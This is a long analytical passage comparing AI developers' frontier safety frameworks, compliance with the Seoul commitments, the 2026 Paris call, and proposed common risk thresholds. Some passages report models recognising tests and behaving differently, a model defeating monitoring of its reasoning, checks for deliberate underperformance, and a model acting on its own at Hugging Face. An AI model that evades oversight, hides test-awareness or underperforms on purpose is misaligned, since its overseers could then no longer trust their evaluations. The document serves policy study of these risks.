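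Google can also accept the risk without further safeguards if the model is "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. This is the weakest part of the design because a model at this level is, by definition, good at understanding its situation and evading oversight, so it may also recognise when its inclinations are being tested and behave well.

### How Google applied the levels to Gemini

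According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active. The alert threshold is meant to prompt a closer look before a model reaches the critical level.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported that Google first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's skill in that field. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed.

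In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi noted that Google could not rule out that its model had reached various thresholds. A model reaches the stealth level if Google cannot rule out the danger. For the other levels, Google has rules for when an assessment indicates that a model has or has not reached the level, but none for an inconclusive result. In 2025, Anthropic had a rule for inconclusive results and treated a model with such a result as dangerous.

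Argon was also much more aware of being tested than earlier models. It could often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, though doing so lowered its performance on hard tasks. thezvi found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant.

Still, Google published far more than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It publicly released an experimental version of that model in March 2025 without any safety results. A short model card followed about three weeks later, but critics complained that it had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its promises. In its defence, Google said the first release was experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

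Google's reporting had improved by July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated its level of detail on biological and chemical risks "moderate", compared with "high" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Google's framework still sets no deadline for publishing test results. Under it, Google commits to assessing a model before general release, but only "aims" to tell governments when a model reaches a critical level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

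The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but criticised the new governance section as thin. The section is a single paragraph that doesn't name the body that accepts the remaining risk or any of its members.

### Meta's named catastrophes

Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the capabilities that could cause them. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, lists eight such outcomes: three involving cyberattacks and fraud, three involving chemical and biological weapons, and two involving loss of control over AI. The criteria for the list closely resemble those OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track, so the list excludes harms that are both slow and reversible.

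For each outcome, Meta staff write "threat scenarios" and identify the abilities a model would need. In one cyber scenario, an AI system automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software at a much lower cost than expert teams, who would need a month or more to find them. The loss-of-control outcomes instead describe the failure of a precaution, in which Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in use. Meta defines them this way because nobody can list all the harms that might follow, while the controls that have to fail first are easier to identify.

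Until April, Meta mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which it defines as being an essential controlling factor. It now mainly asks whether a model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. Suppose a model teaches a gang in a week what a hired expert could have taught them in a year. The model is not essential, since the gang could have hired the expert, but it would probably count as a material factor.

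| Tier | What puts a model there now | What follows now | What followed before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy | Release |
| High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Do not release |
| Critical | Its continued development could substantially contribute, or its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and deploy only once safeguards bring them down to moderate or lower | Stop |

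With these two changes, more models reach the upper tiers, but the tiers have milder consequences. Meta has kept more of "Stop" than the table suggests. It explains that locking down a critical model's weights is incompatible with active development, so work would in practice have to wait for validated safeguards. However, Meta promises that lockdown only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to the High tier.

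### The move to Muse and the place of open weights

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, the day after the date on the new framework. Meta rated the model High without safeguards because it could not rule out that releasing it that way would contribute to a threat scenario. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a version with a different reasoning set-up, keeps that rating and puts the risk after safeguards at "moderate or lower".

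Under Meta's old framework, a High rating meant "Do not release", but the test for High was also harder to meet, and a model that only might contribute to a catastrophe may never have reached it. Meta therefore did not necessarily drop the rule in order to release Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. Meta's illustrative minimum on such a test, BioTIER, is 80% safe responses, or 40% when testers use typical methods of attack, so a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests in an attack and still pass.

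Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's launch. Google was criticised for a delay of about the same length, although Meta had described some of its findings on launch day. Meta promises to publish such reports "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. Its follow-up analysis found that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or launch decisions.

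Meta's risk tiers depend partly on how a model is released, which suits a company that releases models in several ways. The same model might be rated Moderate inside Meta's own app and High as a download. For an open-weight release, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and Meta itself trains the model in dangerous fields to estimate the most they could achieve.

This makes an open release much harder to justify once a model's raw abilities reach High. The safeguards that brought Muse Spark down a tier included refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away. Meta first released Muse Spark in its own assistant, Meta AI, where it could still add filters or withdraw access. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the later release of version 1.1 to outside developers through an online interface. Meta assessed that version under the same framework. If Meta moves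 a model from closed to open release, it must update the safety report, but it cannot recall the copies if the update is wrong.

### xAI's test scores

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, had two numerical conditions for release:

- the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio
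- its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie

Six months earlier, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) had proposed a placeholder threshold of 15% on a virology test, listing the expert average of 22.1% for reference. The company later kept the test as a benchmark but set no threshold for it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), issued in December to comply with California's new law, kept both August numbers.

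Outsiders can use published numbers to catch a company making an exception. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by ailabwatch on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that xAI had played down the MASK result for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule contained no exception for coding models. The post's main complaint was that the test itself had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

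A more serious flaw was that both numbers measured something xAI could improve without making the model less capable. If a model answers too many restricted questions, the company can train it to refuse them. OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests on protected models because of the same weakness. The pass mark also stayed the same however capable the model became, so a 4% answer rate counted equally for a model that knew little virology and for one that knew more than the experts. And because only the average counted, a model that answered 9 of 200 restricted questions would pass at 4.5%, even if all nine covered the same crucial step in making a weapon.

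MASK has a similar problem. A developer can train a model to do well on a published honesty test, and the model may learn to be honest mainly in situations that resemble the test. xAI warned that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised it was being tested.

A score can be a better trigger when training tends to raise it towards the threshold. Meta's first cybersecurity test gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and withholds the planned release until it has completed harder tests. If every challenge were equally difficult and every try independent, a model would need a success rate of only about 13% per try to reach 75% in ten. Better training makes a model more likely to reach the threshold, and a company would struggle to hold the score down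 without making the model worse at ordinary programming. The company could still test half-heartedly, or the model could underperform on purpose, so the test also requires good elicitation.

Like xAI, Meta uses benchmark scores. For models with certain abilities, its illustrative criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK. If that score is the share of answers that are not lies, the requirement is looser than xAI's limit. But Meta keeps some of the tests it uses for risk decisions away from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder for them to train for those tests, deliberately or by accident.

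xAI has since abandoned its numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains no numerical thresholds and names no benchmarks. Staff consult "risk tiers" that the document does not define, add a safety margin and reach "an overall judgment". Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU's code of practice, and some of the content is stronger. The framework now covers manipulation, and xAI's security planning must consider state-sponsored attackers, where the December version claimed only to stop thieves who did not work for a state.

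The timing is unfortunate because xAI reported in December that its models were still below a human professional at realistic cyberattacks, but wrote in June that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. It had less reason to worry about exceeding the old limit on restricted questions, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported in April that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. The old numbers were poor measures of danger, but xAI could have replaced them with better ones.

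| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of measurement** | What a model can do | How much a model contributes to a named catastrophe | Test scores until June 2026, and undefined risk tiers since |
| **Trigger** | An alert threshold, then a critical level, with lower tracked levels for some risks | A substantial contribution to any threat scenario | Formerly a 1 in 20 answer rate or a 1 in 2 dishonesty rate, and now a judgment that the risk is unacceptable |
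| **Required action** | A response plan at the alert, and a safety case before general release at a critical level | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, before release at High and before further development at Critical | No development or release until xAI judges the risk acceptable |
| **Decision-maker** | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named |
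| **Outside check** | Outside experts as needed, with no power to block a release | Outside experts where appropriate, and published reports | Outside testers with early access to some models, and no stated power to block a release |

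## The Seoul commitments and how well companies kept them

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI define danger differently, but all three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and define the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. According to the UK government, the companies also committed to accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety.

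Companies chose their own thresholds, so the same promise could allow very different behavior. Suppose one company accepts at most a 1% chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and another accepts up to 10%. If each builds a model with a 5% chance of causing one and cannot lower that risk, the commitment requires the first company to stop but allows the second to release its model.

The deadline for publishing was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Companies faced no sanction for missing it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

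Companies' earlier conduct gave some reason to doubt that they would keep the Seoul commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the promised access.

### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

More companies signed after the summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added names as late as February 2025, for a total of twenty signatories. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

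METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had not published a safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the deadline easily, since all three had frameworks by September 2024. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published the final version six months later, without some of the draft's capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

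Twelve of the twenty companies published a safety framework, a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Smaller developers such as Naver and Cohere might never have written one otherwise. But publicity was the only pressure on the other eight, and most of it was not about them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians complained of broken Seoul promises by Google, which had published its framework on time.

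### What METR counted

A company could publish a framework that left out the thresholds or the promise to stop. METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, and eleven deal with the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, while those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not.

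Nine frameworks have conditions for halting a release and eight have conditions for halting development, but the two groups only partly overlap. Magic, which builds coding models, has conditions only for halting development, while Amazon and xAI have them only for halting a release. Six companies have thresholds and both kinds of condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading, only these six of the twenty signatories had put in writing everything they promised at Seoul.

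That reading is a little harsh, because a company could define intolerable risk without a capability threshold. NVIDIA, for example, scores risks by multiplying their likelihood, severity and observability.

In another way METR's figures are generous, because METR counted whether an element was present, not how strong it was. Cohere's framework is one of the twelve, although it deals with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Cohere left out the risk of AI systems acting on their own because it considered the research on that risk immature. A new count might also give Anthropic and Meta the same marks as before, since both still have conditions for delaying a model, even though they softened them in 2026.

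### Grades for the text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also tried to measure the strength of the twelve frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave initial scores from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Two others checked the scores for consistency.

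Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI was close behind with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The criteria cover four equally weighted areas. The median company scored between 16% and 21% in each, so the areas differ mainly in what the best companies have managed. The researchers therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion.

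| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The 54% is the study's most useful figure for anyone who wants a common standard, because it comes entirely from commitments that companies have already published. No company can say a commitment is impossible to write when a competitor has written it. But the figure doesn't show that any one company has the resources to carry out all of these commitments at once.

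Even the combined framework would have large gaps. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability of harm of a given severity. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, though Meta has since published illustrative minimums of that kind. Almost every company scored zero for having a process to find types of danger that nobody has listed yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

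Of the marks, the one for the commitment to halt bears most directly on the Seoul commitments. The highest was 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. xAI's mark is surprising because METR had found no conditions for halting development in the company's framework. SaferAI's researchers gave xAI credit for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", but noted that the wording was heavily hedged. Careful readers can disagree about whether that is a commitment at all, which makes it hard to enforce.

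The researchers acknowledge the limits of their method. A company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. The researchers also graded whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch anything. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and its 2026 rewrite might score differently.

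SaferAI also has a conflict of interest because it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but I would not put much weight on G42's rank.

The low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and the researchers call it aspirational. How the companies compare with each other is more informative than how far each one falls from 100%.

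### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they write. Up to 3 June, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

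The overall scores below use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | D− | F |
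| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety," the institute's name for a company's preparations against losing control of very advanced AI. Between the two editions, four companies' overall grades fell and only Meta's rose.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both the index and the SaferAI study, though neither company got a good mark in either. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind for the explicitness of its text, but the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind the better grade overall and for its framework.

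The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

It is hard to settle whether these companies have broken the Seoul promise. The British government's summary said that companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", and it mentioned no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes its commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, which seems incompatible with that summary. But a company that sets its own threshold can define intolerable risk as only the risk it adds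 to what rivals have already created, and so keep the promise while risk creep continues.

Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy are arguments for changing the promise, but they do not show that the company kept it.

The index has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these issues and chose the panel, which includes the founders of two advocacy groups. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Some indicators, such as those on current harms, have little to do with what companies promised at Seoul.

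The evidence also predates the most severe tests of company conduct, which were the Hugging Face breach in July and the later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use began, which was sound advice at the time of the breach.

### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the index (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published a safety framework. Only Z.ai had promised one, when it signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI. Two other Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, were on METR's list of companies without a framework.

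The Future of Life Institute thinks the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation and not their own leadership on safety. This probably explains how Z.ai and Alibaba could get a D− for frameworks they had not published. The institute credited Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with safety work in both its model team and its security team. It criticised complete reliance on government guidance as passive.

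That criticism assumes that companies should write their own rules, which is the American and British approach. A Chinese developer might reasonably answer that following the state's rules is a firmer commitment than a voluntary document that the company can amend. Seventeen Chinese companies also made a joint safety pledge in December 2024, so a company without a framework may still take precautions.

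A developer could probably meet most of the Chinese technical standard described earlier without deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much. If a Chinese company has made that decision privately, nobody outside the company can compare its threshold with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### The Paris call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting ended with a new declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as building on the Seoul commitments and other agreements.

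The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. They will also share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

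Developers separately promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that stops an open-weight model from refusing requests, but make no specific promise about it.

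The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The other nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements.

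BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The United States had been invited, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists its Treasury secretary among those who took part. xAI is on neither list. Of the nine companies on both lists, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed at Seoul, so the new declaration covers a quarter of the earlier signatories. Mistral signed the declaration four months after the Future of Life Institute urged it to publish a full safety framework, which had been overdue since February 2025.

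The Paris call is broader than the Seoul commitments but less specific. At Seoul, companies promised a particular document by a particular date, so METR could check who had delivered it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement of the Paris call gave no timetable or sanctions. Companies also promised at Seoul not to build or release a model whose risks they could not contain. In the Paris text, they promise to have a means of shutting a model down but do not say what level of risk would oblige them to use it.

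The Paris call does improve on Seoul by aiming for a common framework, whereas companies at Seoul each promised to write their own. It also explicitly mentions training and internal use, which fits the events of 2026, when OpenAI's worst incident occurred during testing.

Neither agreement has its own enforcement body, although the Paris signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter in countries that have such standards and a regulator able to apply them, but it adds nothing yet in other countries. The standards may also differ between countries. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

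Critics focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Defenders can point out that the call is only a start. The British government intends to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, and the United States and China are both members.

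## The attempt to put all developers' thresholds on one scale

The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Building one requires working out whether OpenAI's High threshold means the same as a Critical Capability Level at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They propose a common minimum, which they call a floor, for cyberattacks and another for automated AI research, but they found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

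### Converting capability into expected harm

OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, and Google defines its level by the harm a model would add, so a model can reach one without reaching the other. Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack they calculate:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The method sums the harm that the AI model adds to each kind of attack, then multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model.

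In their example of ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half of these succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

Ten such calculations add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. The total depends heavily on how the model is released.

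| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights open to download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

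They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on frontier models. They treat the figure only as a rough guide because the law applies it to damage from a single incident, while the totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. To bring the total below $1 billion, a company's controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

They acknowledge that most of their inputs are guesses. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They give no source for the exposure factors. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders, although their conclusion about public access would hold even if that help were substantial. If defenders cancelled out all the extra low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain.

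A more basic problem with the dollar figures is that a company can't use them to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime, and that part stays the same however well a model performs in a simulated network attack. By the same method, a model that never completed such an attack would still add that much, so both models would be about fifty times or more over the limit.

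The table's bottom row is also too reassuring. It covers misuse by people, such as insiders and thieves, but leaves out models that act on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in the month the paper appeared.

### One completed attack as the trigger

Anterola and colleagues base their cyber floor on The Last Ones rather than on the dollar figures. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test models. The model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Under the proposal, a company must strengthen its safeguards if its model completes the attack even once, working with 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools.

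This floor is attractive because it is hard to dispute. No model completed the attack before 2026, so the first success marks a visible change, whereas a company could argue with any particular percentage.

To guard against flukes, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. In practice this adds nothing, because the lower end is zero only if the model never succeeds. A single success in ten tries passes, with a lower end of about 0.25% at 95% confidence.

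Missing a dangerous model is the greater worry. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 60% chance of failing all ten tries, and testers would need about 60 tries to bring that chance below 5%. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of tries in advance but does not specify a number.

They also sketch higher steps for models that find flaws in real software and for models that break into hardened networks. Outsiders could check the lowest step today, but they acknowledge that nobody has the power to enforce it.

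### What three successes in ten mean at each company

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

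The table applies this one result to the rules that each company had that month.

| Company | Rule | What the result settles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Too little for the first condition, and no answer on the second |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Too little for either condition |
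| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Undecided until Google says how much harm is severe |
| Meta | A substantial contribution to a named catastrophe | Undecided without an analysis of Meta's scenarios |
| xAI | Numerical limits on restricted biology answers and on dishonesty | Nothing, since neither limit concerns cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

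Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. They are probably right, but the simulated attack cannot show this because the network was not "reasonably hardened". They also cite better evidence, which bears directly on the definition's second condition. The model discovered a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD without human help.

Google's wording is more open to interpretation. At a 30% success rate, the added damage from attacks on large companies, estimated by the expected-harm method, is $9 billion a year under public access but only about $80 million if the developer vets every customer. Google gives no figure for severe damage, so it is unclear whether either amount qualifies.

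For Meta, the more useful AISI result is Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges. Meta's first screening test uses simpler challenges, so the model would very probably have reached a provisional High.

Anthropic had no rule to apply, because it had dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February without ever setting a threshold for them.

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack less often. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and introduced new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Formal obligations therefore applied to the weaker model but not to the stronger one, for which Anthropic could still choose its own precautions. The proposed floor would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

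### A harder test that fits the wording better

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

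This test is close to OpenAI's Critical condition on new kinds of attack against hardened targets. The results also agree with OpenAI's earlier ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. An outside test can therefore separate two of a company's levels where the company did, at least for these models.

A company that wanted a lower rating could still dispute the word "hardened". Nobody was monitoring the network, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

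The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on one test, The Last Ones, but then failed every attempt at another, Zero Energy. Any common scale will need several tests of different difficulty, and someone will have to keep building harder ones.

### Biological weapons: similar words, missing measurements

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons resemble one another more than their cyber thresholds do. All three describe significant help for people with limited training or resources. But companies can interpret similar wording differently. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic conceded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" met the wording of its higher threshold, CB-2, read literally. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it.

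To measure the risk, they divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so P is the product of the chances of success at each. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of formulating the agent. Perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall chance of success, while help that raised the chance of formulating the agent to 10% would multiply it by ten.

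Existing tests mostly measure the stages that depend on information. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which experts average about 22%, but this is weak evidence of whether a novice could do the physical work. There is no test that covers every stage, has been validated by more than one company, and is still difficult for current models. Testers also cannot check their estimates against real events, because there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks.

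Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what setting a floor would require, but do not set one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at the acquisition, formulation and delivery stages, and simulations would combine the estimates. The floor might apply if AI doubled the chance of success in the simulations' more pessimistic results. Anterola and colleagues do not expect the physical barriers to last indefinitely, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening them.

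### AI research at five times the usual pace

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold, a company gains one extra year of progress over twelve months. OpenAI's Critical level specifies a fivefold pace for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes 15 months of progress in that time and also gains one extra year. Anterola and colleagues adopt five times the usual pace for at least three months as the common floor, because it is the less demanding limit on developers and is compatible with Google's vaguer wording.

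They then apply the floor to Mythos Preview, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview, which appeared 134 days later, scored 161, a gain of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the new rate was 2.7 times the old one, well below the fivefold floor.

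The two thresholds match only at those durations. A company that kept up four times the usual pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the floor, while one that kept up five times the pace for three months would reach it after gaining only one extra year.

The common floor also measures acceleration that has already happened, whereas Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared its own threshold met in November. METR estimated the acceleration at only 1.9, so a company that followed just the common floor would have had no reason to act. Choosing a limit that all three companies already accept makes agreement easier, but it gives up the earlier warning provided by the strictest company's own threshold.

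### Why the same model gets different scores

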